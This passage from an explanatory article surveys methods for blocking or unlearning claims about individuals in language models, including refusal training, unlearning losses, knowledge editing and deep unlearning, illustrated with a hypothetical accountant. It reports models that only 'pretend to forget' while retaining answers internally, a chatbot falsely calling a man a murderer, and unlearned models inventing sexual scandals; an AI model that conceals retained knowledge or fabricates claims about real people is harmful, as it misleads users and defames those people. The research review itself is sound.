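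The researchers also reused questions about one person for another. They changed a question about the nationality of the poet Robert Burns to one about the nationality of Darrell Hammond, who was in the forget set, and paired it with a refusal. For people in the retain set, they used the original model's own reply to the reused question as the desired answer. For example, when the question is whether the musician Brian Eno has won any awards from the American Film Institute, the desired answer is that he has not.

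Without copying, the model might associate refusals with the topics that came up for the target people. If the same question about nationality gets a refusal for one person and an answer for another, only the name can explain the difference. But the method is risky for someone like Berg, because the desired answers for the retain set come from the original model, whether or not they are true. If Berg were in that set and someone copied a question about criminal convictions to her, the training could reinforce the false claim.

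#### What the model lost

Two scores measure the result, each relative to the model's accuracy before the training:

Forget score = 1 − (accuracy on the forget set after training ÷ accuracy before)

Retain score = accuracy on the retain set after training ÷ accuracy before

A perfect method would score 100% on both. If the model answered 90% of the questions about other people correctly before training, a retain score of 68% would mean that it answered about 61% correctly afterward.

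The researchers compared two ways of preserving the model's answers about other people. One continued to train the model on correct answers about them. The other penalised the model when its probabilities for those answers moved away from the original model's.

| Refusal | Protection for other people | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the person | Stay close to the original probabilities | 94% | 68% |
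| Names the person | Keep training on correct answers | 81% | 76% |
| "I don't know" | Stay close to the original probabilities | 96% | 52% |
| "I don't know" | Keep training on correct answers | 90% | 61% |
| Names the person | None | 100% | 0.1% |
| "I don't know" | None | 96% | 3% |

In the setting with the best average, the model lost 94% of its accuracy on the target people and almost a third of its accuracy on other people. The better-balanced setting kept about three quarters of the accuracy on other people, but also about a fifth of the accuracy on the targets. Answering "I don't know" suppressed slightly more about the targets and considerably more about everyone else. Without any protection, the model learned to refuse or fail on almost every question about a person.

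When the model had to stay close to its original probabilities, naming the person in the refusals raised the retain score from 52% to 64%, and copying questions raised it further to 68%. When the researchers instead kept training on correct answers, naming the person raised the retain score from 61% to 76% but lowered the forget score from 90% to 71%. Copying questions then raised the forget score to 81%.

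These losses barely showed up in the usual tests of general ability. Average accuracy on five standard benchmarks was 62.5% for the original model, 60.8% in the first setting and 61.4% in the second. None of these benchmarks measures what a model knows about particular people, so a developer who checked only them would conclude that the training had done little harm.

Blocking fewer people did not make the method more precise, so a single name is not necessarily an easier case than 47. When the researchers put only 1% of the 466 people, about five, in the forget set, the retain score fell to 28%. They attribute this to using equal numbers of examples from the retain and forget sets in each round of training. Five people yield few questions, so the model was trained on few examples of questions about others that it should still answer. A company that wanted to block one person could use far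 more of these examples, at greater cost, and would probably get a better result.

The experiment has other limits as a guide to Berg's case. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and larger models may separate names better. The model had also learned much more about the people tested than it would have about an accountant who once testified at a trial. The scores don't measure how the model responded to prompts about a namesake, or to a description such as "the accountant who gave evidence".

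Most importantly, the method trains the model to refuse every question about a person. Liu and colleagues intended this, but they list the lack of more selective protection as a limitation. Even a model with forget and retain scores of 100% would suppress Berg's testimony, her career and the correction that she was never convicted. The retain score would not reflect this loss because, like the TOFU questions, it covers only other people.

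### From one person to one fact

A model could instead learn a general skill, withholding whatever the operator marks in the prompt. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained three small open models to do this. The prompt contains a piece of information between two special markers, followed by a question. If "Paris" is marked and the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot". If "Japan" is marked, it should answer the same question normally. The training minimises the sum of two losses:

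L = −Σ log P("forgot" | target, question) − Σ log P(correct answer | target, question)

The first sum covers questions that ask for the marked information, and the second covers all other questions. Since the Eiffel Tower question can appear in either sum, the model has to compare the question with the marked target. The test used targets that had not been marked during training, so memorising a list of forbidden words would not have helped.

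The models were trained on questions about real authors. The table shows how often they correctly replied "forgot" and how often they correctly answered a question that was not about the target.

| Model | Authors: "forgot" / answered | General knowledge: "forgot" / answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85% / 80% | 92.3% / 42.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% / 80% | 89.7% / 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% / 75% | 46.2% / 74.4% |

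The scores on authors are all multiples of five, so each may rest on as few as 20 questions. The "answered" figures are plain accuracy, unlike Liu and colleagues' retain score, and some of the missing answers may be facts the models never learned. Still, the skill transferred unevenly to general knowledge, a new subject. The Llama models reliably withheld the target but correctly answered fewer than half of the other questions, while Mistral failed to withhold more than half of the targets.

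The training mainly made the models more selective. Before training, Llama 2 13B answered "forgot" for every marked target about authors when the prompt included a few worked examples, but it correctly answered only 10% of the questions it should have answered. After training, it correctly answered 80% of them.

This approach combines a standing instruction with refusal training. An operator could train the model once to handle many requests, and could lift a block by removing its target from the prompt. The information would stay in the model. Takashiro and colleagues found that the correct answer was still present in the middle layers and that the models switched to "forgot" only at the last layer, so they write that the models "pretend to forget". As with an output filter, the operator would also have to keep Berg's medical secret on file.

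A marked target such as "Paris" is also simpler than a claim about a person. The model withholds "Paris" as an answer whichever landmark the user asks about. If an operator marked "fraud conviction", the model might withhold the employer's conviction as well as the broker's. To block only one of them, the target would have to combine a person with a statement about that person, and the Eiffel Tower example does not show whether a model can learn such a target.

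Commercial developers already train models whose refusals depend on something other than the request. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra so that the model can refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. That flag increases refusals across a range of requests rather than blocking a single statement.

#### Which examples would a block on one claim need?

To build training data for a single claim, a developer might extend the method in *Learning to Refuse*, where Liu and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the name. To isolate one fact, the developer would also have to keep the name and change the question. Each invented example below rules out a shortcut the model could otherwise learn.

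| Training question | Desired reply | Shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Did a court convict the accountant Anna Berg of fraud? | A refusal or a correction | Answering everything as before |
| Did the accountant Anna Berg give evidence at the trial? | Yes | Refusing at her name |
| Did a court convict her former employer of fraud? | Yes | Refusing at the topic |
| Did a court convict the broker Anna Berg of fraud? | Yes | Refusing when the name and topic occur together |

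A developer would need many versions of each. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Takashiro and colleagues tested a set like this. The fourth row is likely to be the hardest, because it differs from the first by one word and requires the opposite treatment. According to Lu and colleagues, a refusal spreads most easily between prompts this similar.

Even a model that handled all four rows could still make the false claim. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but the model can mention a conviction when the user hasn't asked about one. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely said that he had murdered his sons. Training it to refuse only questions about murder would not have prevented that answer, and if it also refused "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", his whole biography would be blocked. The developer would have to add open questions to the training data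 and pair them with accurate biographies that omit the claim.

If the claim is false, the developer can use the same kind of training to teach the model to answer "No, she was a witness" instead of refusing. Like a filter's fixed replacement sentence, this correction could also appear in answers about the broker.

A very narrow refusal can give away a true but private fact. Suppose a model refuses only when someone asks whether Berg has been treated for depression. A user who asks about diabetes, asthma and depression gets "I have no information about that" for the first two and a refusal for the third, and can guess why. To keep the secret, the model would have to give the same reply to every question about Berg's health, and preferably to such questions about other private people too. The block therefore has to be wider than the fact, even if the developer could train a narrower one.

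## Can one fact be removed from a model without damaging others?

Unlearning is meant to remove the information about Anna Berg's depression by changing the model's weights. If the information were really gone, a refusal could not reveal it. But no weight stores only one fact, so a change that weakens the model's recall of the claim about Berg can also weaken its recall of her career, her employer or other people's trials.

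Most experiments on unlearning use small open models. Like the experiment on refusals about named people, they divide the questions into a forget set and a retain set. The "3B" in a name such as Llama 3.2 3B means that the model has about 3 billion weights.

### Four ways to make a model forget

Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives the listed answer to each question. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. It changes the weights to make this sum as low as possible:

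L = Σ log P(answer | question), over the forget set

When the probability of an answer falls from 1 to 0.01, its logarithm drops by 4.6, and a further fall to 0.0001 lowers it by another 4.6. Training can therefore always lower the logarithm further by changing the weights more, even long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the formula has no term that protects other knowledge.

The usual remedy is to add a retain term, which keeps training the model on correct answers to other questions:

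L = Σ log P(answer | question), over the forget set − Σ log P(answer | question), over the retain set

Some versions instead penalise changes to the model's original probabilities on the retain set. Both approaches protect only the questions in that set and anything similar enough to them, so the developer has to guess in advance which knowledge is at risk.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits how hard the training pushes. It compares the new model with the original one through the ratio r = P_new(answer | question) / P_original(answer | question), and minimises

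L = (2/β) × the average of log(1 + r^β), over the forget set

Here β is a positive number that the developer chooses. With β = 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start and about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely. The loss can barely fall any further after that, so the changes to the model become very small. With β close to zero, the method behaves like gradient ascent. Developers usually add a retain term here too.

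The fourth approach disturbs the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers into which it converts each token and its context. The best-known example, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), picks a random direction u and a length c. It then pushes every representation z from the forget set towards the same point, while keeping representations from the retain set near their original values z₀:

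L = average of ‖z − c·u‖², over the forget set + w × average of ‖z − z₀‖², over the retain set

The weight w sets the balance between the two. If the push succeeds completely, the model's later layers receive the same numbers for every forbidden question, so they can't process those questions differently.

None of these formulas depends on whether an answer is true, so a developer could use them on Berg's invented conviction as well as on a real one. They also don't specify what the model should answer instead, which matters a lot when the question is about a person.

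### Tests on invented people

A model should perhaps forget where J.K. Rowling lives but still be able to name her books. To test this kind of selective unlearning without using real private data, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, had GPT-4 invent authors and trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B on questions about them until the models answered practically all of them correctly. The goal was then to make the models forget each author's parents, email address and home address but retain the author's genre, birth details and awards.

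The table gives the results for Llama. The last column is the average score on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which was 44.0% before unlearning.

| Method | Private facts suppressed | Public facts kept | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 96.6% | 2.5% | 30.3% |
| Ascent, with unrelated text as the retain set | 97.7% | 2.4% | 41.5% |
| Ascent, with the authors' public facts as the retain set | 90.4% | 66.0% | 41.5% |
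| MemFlex | 83.0% | 81.8% | 42.8% |

Plain gradient ascent removed nearly everything about the authors and damaged the model generally. Adding unrelated text to protect the model repaired most of the general damage but none of the damage to the authors' public facts. General tests showed a loss of only 2.4 points, even though the model had lost the authors' awards along with their addresses. Retaining the public facts themselves reduced the loss to a third of those facts.

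Tian and colleagues propose MemFlex, which computes the weight changes that would serve forgetting and those that would serve retention in each module. It then trains only the modules where the forgetting change is large and points in a different direction from the retaining one. On Qwen, it suppressed 89.4% of the private facts and kept 78.2% of the public ones. These results may overstate the performance of every method that trains on the public facts, because the paper's definitions use the same retained questions for training and scoring.

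The selectivity was also fragile. When the researchers put an ordinary opening such as "You are a helpful assistant" before each question, ascent with the public facts as its retain set did much worse and produced nonsense, while MemFlex was less affected. They also trained a small separate classifier, RoBERTa, as an external filter to tell private questions from public ones. It correctly identified 83.6% of the private questions and 96.3% of the public ones, separating them better than any of the unlearning methods. With the ordinary opening added, however, it recognised only 51.3% of the private questions.

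Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, used a more tightly controlled test called bioS. They taught Llama 3.2 1B the occupation and university major of 1,024 invented people, with eight possible occupations and eight possible majors. The model then had to forget the occupations of 256 of them but keep their majors. If it has forgotten an occupation, it should guess correctly about one time in eight, or 12.5%.

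RMU brought the occupations close to that level, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%. Searching for better settings did not close the gap. The formula helps explain this result. RMU drives one group of representations to a single point, and it easily moves the other group too because questions about a person's occupation and major have nearly the same content.

The researchers' own method, PINT, kept the majors at 97% while also bringing the occupations close to guessing. It minimises

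L = λ × HSIC(z, next token), over the forget set + average of ‖z − z₀‖², over the retain set

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures the statistical dependence between the representation and the token that should follow. With suitable settings, it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The number λ controls how strongly the model forgets. Representations of different people can still differ under this formula, as long as the differences don't predict the people's occupations.

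Shkabrii and colleagues also prove a limit on what remains. Let EM be the share of forgotten tokens that the model still predicts correctly, and EM⊥ the share it would get right if its predictions had no connection to the text. Then

EM − EM⊥ ≤ C × √HSIC

where C is small if similar representations lead to similar predictions. Lowering HSIC therefore lowers the ceiling on memorisation, unless C grows at the same time. In their experiments, C never grew enough to cancel the gain.

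bioS is the clearest demonstration that a model can lose one fact about a person and keep another. It is also about as favourable as such a test can be. Every person has the same two attributes, each attribute has eight possible values, and the retain set consists of exactly the kind of fact that the test then checks. For Berg, a developer would have to protect an open-ended biography. The method does work on a large model, at least for another purpose: on Llama 3 70B, it cut accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity from 53.0% to 27.6%, where guessing would give 25%, and general knowledge fell by only 0.2 percentage points. That experiment did not involve facts about people.

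Images complicate the task, because a photograph of someone can bring up everything the model associates with them. *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AMU-Bench, a benchmark in which a model is given a picture of an invented person and has to forget one attribute, such as the school they attended, while keeping the rest of the profile. The main results cover LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 3B, with deletions affecting 5% of the profiles.

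The paper concludes that other facts about the same person are harder to preserve than facts about other people. LLaVA's results on fill-in-the-blank questions fit this conclusion, as the model did worse on the same people's other attributes than on untouched profiles in 12 of 15 comparisons. But on these questions Qwen did better on the same people in all 15, answering 10% to 18% of the questions about them correctly and at most 10% of those about others. The two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty for each model before any unlearning, so the comparison is weak evidence about damage.

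AMU-Bench is more convincing as a warning that forgetting should be tested with more than one kind of question. Its proposed method, CLRP, reduced LLaVA's fill-in-the-blank accuracy on short attributes, such as a person's employer, to 4%. But when the model answered freely, the overlap between its words and the correct answer was still 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. An older method reduced that overlap to 0.07, but the model still filled in 32% of the blanks correctly. CLRP was therefore better at suppressing fill-in-the-blank answers, and the older method was better at suppressing free answers. CLRP changes the model's internal signals while it answers and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is closer to a filter inside the model than to unlearning in the strict sense.

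### Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on real people. Its benchmark, SUITE, has four topics to forget. Two are historical events, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Salem witch trials. The other two are Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship, the legal arrangement under which other people controlled her affairs for 13 years. For Jobs and Spears, the model should forget a sensitive part of the person's life and still know the rest.

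Each topic consists of 25 facts. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question leaves out the name, for example by asking which biochemistry expert on Apple's board advised the company's co-founder on cancer treatment. Every question comes in 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of the questions about it elicits it. Training never includes the indirect questions, so a method that only teaches the model to react to "Steve Jobs" should fail on them.

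The retained questions measure damage at 16 distances from the target, called tiers. Tier 0 covers other facts about the same subject.

| Tier | Steve Jobs's illness | Britney Spears's conservatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | His biography and career | Her albums and music videos |
| 1 | His leadership and famous quotations | Her performances and choreography |
| 5 | Tim Cook and Apple after Jobs | Amanda Bynes's conservatorship |
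| 7 | The history of cancer research | Involuntary psychiatric holds in California |
| 15 | The semiconductor industry | The MTV Video Music Awards |

The training data contains questions from tiers 0 to 10, and the test adds new questions from those tiers and all of tiers 11 to 15. Further questions test general knowledge, apply the structure of the forbidden sentences to a different subject, or use words from the topic in a different sense.

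#### Better examples helped almost every method

Peleg and colleagues first compared two sets of training data on the Challenger disaster, using Llama 3.2 3B. In the simpler set, modelled on an earlier benchmark, the questions to forget were all direct, and the retained questions came from tiers 1 to 5. The fuller set added reverse questions, as well as retained questions about the shuttle itself, the wording and the vocabulary. The table shows the share of the 25 facts that the model still revealed in response to at least one question, and the share of all retained questions that it answered correctly. GradDiff combines ascent with a retain term. PDU treats balancing forgetting and retention as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn and JensUn++ train the model to refuse.

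| Method | Simpler data: facts revealed / retained | Fuller data: facts revealed / retained |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100% / 51.1% | 100% / 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% / 23.8% | 4% / 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% / 40.8% | 12% / 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% / 39.5% | 36% / 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% / 46.9% | 100% / 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% / 45.7% | 0% / 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% / 47.1% | 0% / 50.5% |

With the fuller data, every method except RMU removed more of the targeted facts, and every method except NPO preserved more of the other facts. After RMU, direct questions brought out only 8% of the targeted facts, but reverse questions still brought out 96%.

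The effect was even larger on tier 0, the questions about the shuttle's earlier history. The model answered 44% of these correctly before unlearning. After training on the simpler data with four of the six methods, including JensUn++, it could answer none. It refused, for instance, to give the year of Challenger's first flight. With the fuller data, the JensUn++ model answered 36% correctly. The algorithm was the same, so the difference came from the fuller data, which showed the model where the forbidden topic ended.

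Training on the simpler data also produced something like a name filter inside the weights. The researchers asked ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", on subjects such as the Dodge car and the deepest part of the ocean. The RMU model replied with gibberish to all ten. With a lower-case "challenger", its answers were readable but often wrong. Questions about a botanist called Anna Berg could plausibly get gibberish too if the retain set had nothing about other people with her name.

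#### What happened to the two biographies

In the main experiment, the models unlearned the four topics one after another, using the fuller data. The results below are for Llama 3.2 3B after all four rounds of unlearning. The table gives raw counts because each person has 25 facts to forget and 25 test questions in tier 0.

| Method | Facts revealed about Jobs's illness | Correct answers about Jobs's career | Facts revealed about the conservatorship | Correct answers about Spears's music |
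|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22 | 13 | 23 | 9 |
| GradDiff | 4 | 7 | 15 | 4 |
| NPO | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| PDU | 5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| JensUn | 1 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 13 | 3 | 8 |

With either GradDiff or NPO, the model lost nearly half of its correct answers about Jobs's career and more than half of those about Spears's music. On a general-knowledge test, the same GradDiff model lost only 0.8 points, and the NPO model gained 0.2. For NPO, the loss shrank with distance from Jobs, from 46% of correct answers in tier 0 to 22% in tiers 1 to 10 and 7% in tiers 11 to 15. With Spears, the loss was as large in the far tiers as in the middle ones.

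JensUn++ came close to what a person like Jobs might ask for, but its unchanged total of 13 can hide lost answers. In one published example from tier 0, the original model correctly named the college friend who went to India with Jobs in 1974, and the JensUn++ model refused to answer. If that question is one of the 25 behind the total, the JensUn++ model must have correctly answered another that the original got wrong. Each question is worth four percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little here.

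The order of unlearning also affected the answers. The GradDiff model answered the question about the trip to India by repeating the word "space", apparently because of its earlier training on the shuttle disaster. If a company handled requests one at a time, a deletion for one person could damage answers about another.

After Llama unlearned all four topics at once with JensUn++, it revealed one fact about Jobs's illness and kept 11 correct answers about his career. On Ministral 3 3B, however, average accuracy in tier 0, the closest tier, across Jobs, Spears and the shuttle fell from 38.7% to 29.3% when the model unlearned the topics one after another, and to 22.7% when it unlearned all four together. On Qwen 3.5 9B, it fell from 40.0% to 37.3% and 33.3%, respectively. The researchers single out this tier as needing more study.

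#### How JensUn++ draws the line

The method trains the model to answer forbidden questions with a fixed sentence, which for Llama is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." On retained questions, it keeps the model's probabilities close to the original ones. Both parts use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It has an upper limit, unlike the quantity in gradient ascent. The total is

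L = λ_f × α × L_forget + λ_r × L_retain, with α = ‖g_retain‖ / (‖g_forget‖ + ε)

λ_f and λ_r are fixed weights, g is each part's gradient (the direction and strength of its push on the model's output), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The factor α evens out the influence of forgetting and retention. Without it, forgetting dominates early in training, when the model still gives all the forbidden answers, and retention dominates later.

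The researchers also change the training examples in two ways. First, some examples begin with part of the true answer and then switch to the refusal, which teaches the model to stop even after it has started to reveal something. This step reduced the share of Challenger facts that questioning brought out from 48% to zero. Second, each forbidden question is paired with a permitted one of the same form, so that the model can't rely on the form to decide whether to refuse. For example, a question about how many seconds after lift-off the shuttle broke apart is paired with one about how many seconds Usain Bolt needed for the 100 metres. Pairing also helped other methods. With GradDiff, it reduced the share of facts revealed from 40% to 4%.

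JensUn++ is therefore a kind of refusal training, although the researchers call it unlearning. This matters for Berg's depression because a distinctive refusal can still reveal the secret. The JensUn++ models also still held some of the facts. When the researchers trained them further on the retained questions alone, the share of revealed facts rose from 8% to 11% on Llama and from 0% to 23% on Ministral.

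#### What the model says instead

A fixed refusal avoids the false or meaningless answers that older unlearning methods can produce. Asked which incident in 2007 came to define the crisis of a world-famous pop star, the original Llama model correctly answered that Spears had shaved her head. After unlearning with GradDiff and NPO, the models instead invented sexual scandals about her, which could be grounds for a lawsuit. About 84% of GradDiff's replies to forbidden questions and 77% of JensUn's were gibberish, compared with none of JensUn++'s.

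PINT can also lead a model to replace deleted facts with invented ones. In one example from TOFU, the set of questions about fictional authors, a model had learned that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. After unlearning, it called them an actor and a professor of literature. Shkabrii and colleagues regard this as a good sign, because a model that never saw the data also makes up an answer. That is a reasonable test of forgetting, but for a real person, even a perfect deletion can return the model to the state in which it first made up Berg's conviction.

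Precise deletion also takes a lot of work. In SUITE, each topic needed 425 or 450 retained questions for training, many of them about the person or closely related subjects. A developer could easily write such questions about Steve Jobs, but might struggle to find even 25 true facts that the model knows about an accountant who once testified at a trial. Without those facts, the developer has no examples for teaching the model to separate the claim from the rest of her biography. However, SUITE removes 25 facts at a time, and removing one claim may need a smaller change.

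### How far the damage spreads

The losses around Jobs and Spears have a mechanical explanation. There are many ways to make "Paris" a less likely ending for "The capital of France is". The model could lose the fact itself, but it could also lose its grasp of what a capital is, or of what sort of word should follow "is". Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, estimated this overlap by comparing weight changes, much as Lu and colleagues did for refusals. For Llama 3.2 1B, they took the change u that would unlearn France's capital and the change v that would unlearn another fact, and computed

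similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

For Spain's capital, the result was 84%, where 100% would mean identical directions. For less related facts, such as what salt contains, it was around 10% or less. These figures are predictions from the gradients. The researchers did not make the model forget Paris and then count its mistakes about Madrid.

The same measure gave 54% for the statement about Paris in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. By this estimate, unlearning the English sentence would disturb the model's knowledge of Spain's capital far more than its knowledge of the Paris fact in Portuguese. Similarly, training against "A court convicted Anna Berg of fraud" might weaken "A court convicted Berg's employer of fraud" and leave a Finnish translation of the claim almost intact. A good training set seems to reduce this language problem, since questions in French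 and Spanish, along with other tricks, brought out few additional facts in SUITE.

Sondej and Yang's remedy is to take out what the facts have in common before changing the weights. A weight change is the product of two things: the signals entering a part of the model and the corrections flowing back from its error. In both, the researchers identify the patterns that recur most across the training text and subtract them. For the incoming signals, after removing their average, this amounts to

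a_pure = a − Σ (a · p_i) p_i

where a is the signal and p_1, p_2 and so on are the most common patterns. They removed 24 patterns from the signals and 36 from the corrections, so that what was left was more specific to each fact.

One study tested an unlearning method on Llama 3.1 8B with hazardous facts about biology and computer security, stopping as soon as the model's error on ordinary Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%. It then tried to reverse the forgetting by training the model on other facts from the same field. The method held up far better than two older ones that had been allowed 30 times as much damage. In separate runs, forgetting that occurred before the 0.1% mark lasted, while later forgetting was mostly reversible. Crude unlearning probably breaks general knowledge that the hidden fact depends on, and ordinary training repairs that knowledge. If so, more precise deletions also last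 longer.

It is unclear how to apply this to a single claim. The patterns came from the text to be forgotten, which covered many facts. If that text contained only sentences about Berg's conviction, the most common pattern would be the conviction itself, and subtracting it would remove the target. A developer would presumably have to take the common patterns from a broader collection, such as sentences about many people's trials and careers.

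Standard tests can miss even severe damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call knowledge holes, where a model answers a harmless question well before unlearning but badly afterward, although the answer was not in the forget set. The models had unlearned harmful material about subjects such as drugs, weapons and dangerous biology, through four methods that included NPO and RMU. To find holes close to the forgotten material, the researchers took keywords from it and had a language model write harmless questions around them. If a text explained how to mix two substances into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking.

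In the main result, 75.2% of these neighbouring questions got the lowest score, 1 out of 10, which usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible answer. For more distant subjects, the figure was as high as 98.7%. That is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer, because the researchers trained Llama 2 7B to write questions on which the unlearned model failed, and then selected the most successful ones. It does show that the unlearned model fails on some unexpected subjects, where the usual benchmarks had found little loss.

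Ko and colleagues tried to fill the holes by adding the damaged questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning, but new holes appeared elsewhere, and restoring good answers conflicted with keeping the harmful material out. Forgetting one claim about an accountant is a smaller intervention than forgetting a whole category of dangerous content, so it may do much less damage. In both cases, testers who write a fixed list of questions before the unlearning can't anticipate what a particular run will break.

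The facts most closely related to a person are often about other people. An earlier benchmark, RWKU, tests removing knowledge of famous people and also checks related knowledge. Peleg and colleagues object that it chooses those related questions without controlling how closely they relate to the target, which makes it hard to tell how far the damage extends. SUITE's tiers are meant to fix this, but they mix people with companies, laws and events. They therefore don't separately test whether removing a claim about one witness changes the model's answers about the others, which is the case that would matter most to Berg's former colleagues.

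### Replacing a fact instead of removing it

Knowledge editing starts from the same weights but has a more definite aim, which is to replace one answer with another. Many editing methods start by locating the part of the model that produces the answer. In causal tracing, researchers run the model once on a normal sentence and once on a corrupted version that makes it fail. They then copy internal signals from the normal run into the failed one, one location at a time. If this restores the right answer, that location helps produce it, and a method such as ROME changes the weights there.

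For a false claim, this is the more attractive option. A developer could try to replace "convicted" with "a witness", and a user who asked about the rumour would get the correction Berg wants. Other methods remove the claim without replacing it, which leaves the model to produce gibberish or scandal instead. Like a filter's fixed correction, this method doesn't help with a true secret such as her depression.

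Edits can be too narrow. Sondej and Yang cite an investigation of ROME in which an edit to a model's information about "cheese" did not carry over to "fromage". An edit to a claim about "Anna Berg" might likewise fail when a prompt calls her "the accountant who gave evidence". Changing one statement also does not guarantee that the model will change others that follow from it, such as how long she supposedly spent in prison.

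All the unlearning results above come from researchers working on open models, and none of the papers describes a company using its method to handle a person's request in a commercial chatbot. Companies publish so little about how they handle such requests that it is unclear whether any of them uses unlearning. To do so, a company would have to build a retain set for each person, run the training, and check that the model still answers correctly about everything else before deploying the new weights to millions of users. A name can be added to an output filter, or removed from it, in a moment.

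## Can a claim be blocked while the facts that imply it remain?

Suppose an operator deletes from its chatbot the private fact that Anna Berg was treated for depression, without damaging anything else. The chatbot still answers that she spent six weeks at a certain clinic and that the clinic treats only depression, so anyone who asks about both can infer the deleted fact. A more precise deletion would not help, because both remaining answers are true and the operator meant to keep them.

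### What has to go with a deleted fact

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem with sets. K is the set of facts stored in a model, and R is a set of rules for deriving facts from other facts. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) consists of K and every fact that can be derived from it by applying the rules repeatedly.

Let k be the target and U the set of facts that an unlearning method removes, so that K \ U is what remains. The method achieves deep unlearning if

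k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

which means that nobody can derive the target from the remaining facts. Unlearning is superficial if the model has lost k itself but k still follows from the rest. Deep unlearning is minimal if every removed fact had to go, so that no smaller part of U would have been enough.

Imagine that a woman called Clara wants a chatbot to stop revealing who her mother is. The model knows six facts:

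| Number | Fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clara's mother is Eva (the target) |
| 2 | Clara's father is David |
| 3 | David's wife is Eva |
| 4 | Eva's husband is David |
| 5 | Clara's brother is Felix |
| 6 | Felix's mother is Eva |

We assume three rules: a person's mother is their father's wife; if A is B's wife, then B is A's husband, and vice versa; and siblings have the same mother.

If the model knew only facts 1 to 3, deleting fact 1 would be superficial, because Clara's father and his wife are still given by facts 2 and 3, which together imply that Eva is Clara's mother. To hide this, the operator would also have to delete fact 2 or fact 3, whatever the method.

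With all six facts, the operator has to delete at least two besides the target. The smallest solutions delete Clara's father (2) and one of the facts about Felix (5 or 6). The operator could instead keep Clara's father and delete the marriage, but that requires deleting both 3 and 4, along with 5 or 6. This solution deletes three facts besides the target, yet it is also minimal in Wu and colleagues' sense, since none of its deletions is superfluous. Either way, granting Clara's request means deleting true statements that nobody complained about, including some about David, Eva or Felix.

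The rule about the father's wife has exceptions, such as stepmothers, so in real life facts 2 and 3 would support only a good guess. Preventing good guesses takes more deletions than preventing proofs. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a paper about databases that hide some of their values, criticises methods that protect only against exact reconstruction. Its stricter standard, "full deniability", requires that the visible data reveal nothing about the hidden values. By that standard, even a birthplace that Clara shares with Eva might have to be deleted.

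### A test on invented families

Wu and colleagues tested whether existing methods achieve deep unlearning. They invented 100 people connected by 400 family relationships, added 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules for deriving one relationship from others. They trained four small open models on the facts, then tried to make each model forget 55 of the relationships, one at a time. They used four methods, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO).

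Their first score, recall, compares the removed facts U with every minimal set U* and uses the closest match:

recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that closest set that the model retains. Suppose a method removes facts 1, 2 and 3 from Clara's family. The closest minimal sets are {1, 2, 5} and {1, 2, 6}, and the method removed two of the three facts in each, so recall is two thirds. If we use the set with fact 5, facts 3, 4 and 6 should have stayed. The model retains 4 and 6, so accuracy is also two thirds. The method deleted fact 3 unnecessarily, and who Clara's mother is can still be deduced from the facts about Felix.

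Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little other damage. But none of the methods averaged 80% on both recall and accuracy. With recall of at least 80%, the best average accuracy was 77% on Llama 2 7B, using gradient ascent, and 74% on Llama 3 8B, using NPO. At 77% accuracy, hiding one relationship meant that the model lost about 160 of its 700 facts, in addition to those that had to be removed to keep the relationship from being deduced. Facts close to the target were damaged most. With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

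A recall of 80% is also a lenient standard, because the target still follows from the remaining facts whenever recall is below 100%. For some targets, the minimal set contained more than ten facts. However, the researchers gave the methods only the target sentence, so the methods removed supporting facts only by accident. A method that starts with a list of the supporting facts might do much better.

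### Choosing which facts to cut

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, DUMIC, for producing that list. DUMIC searches the model's knowledge for chains of facts that connect the two entities in the target claim. For the claim that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, one chain consists of the facts that Arthur Weasley is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father. A language model discards chains that don't support the target claim, and the remaining facts form a network.

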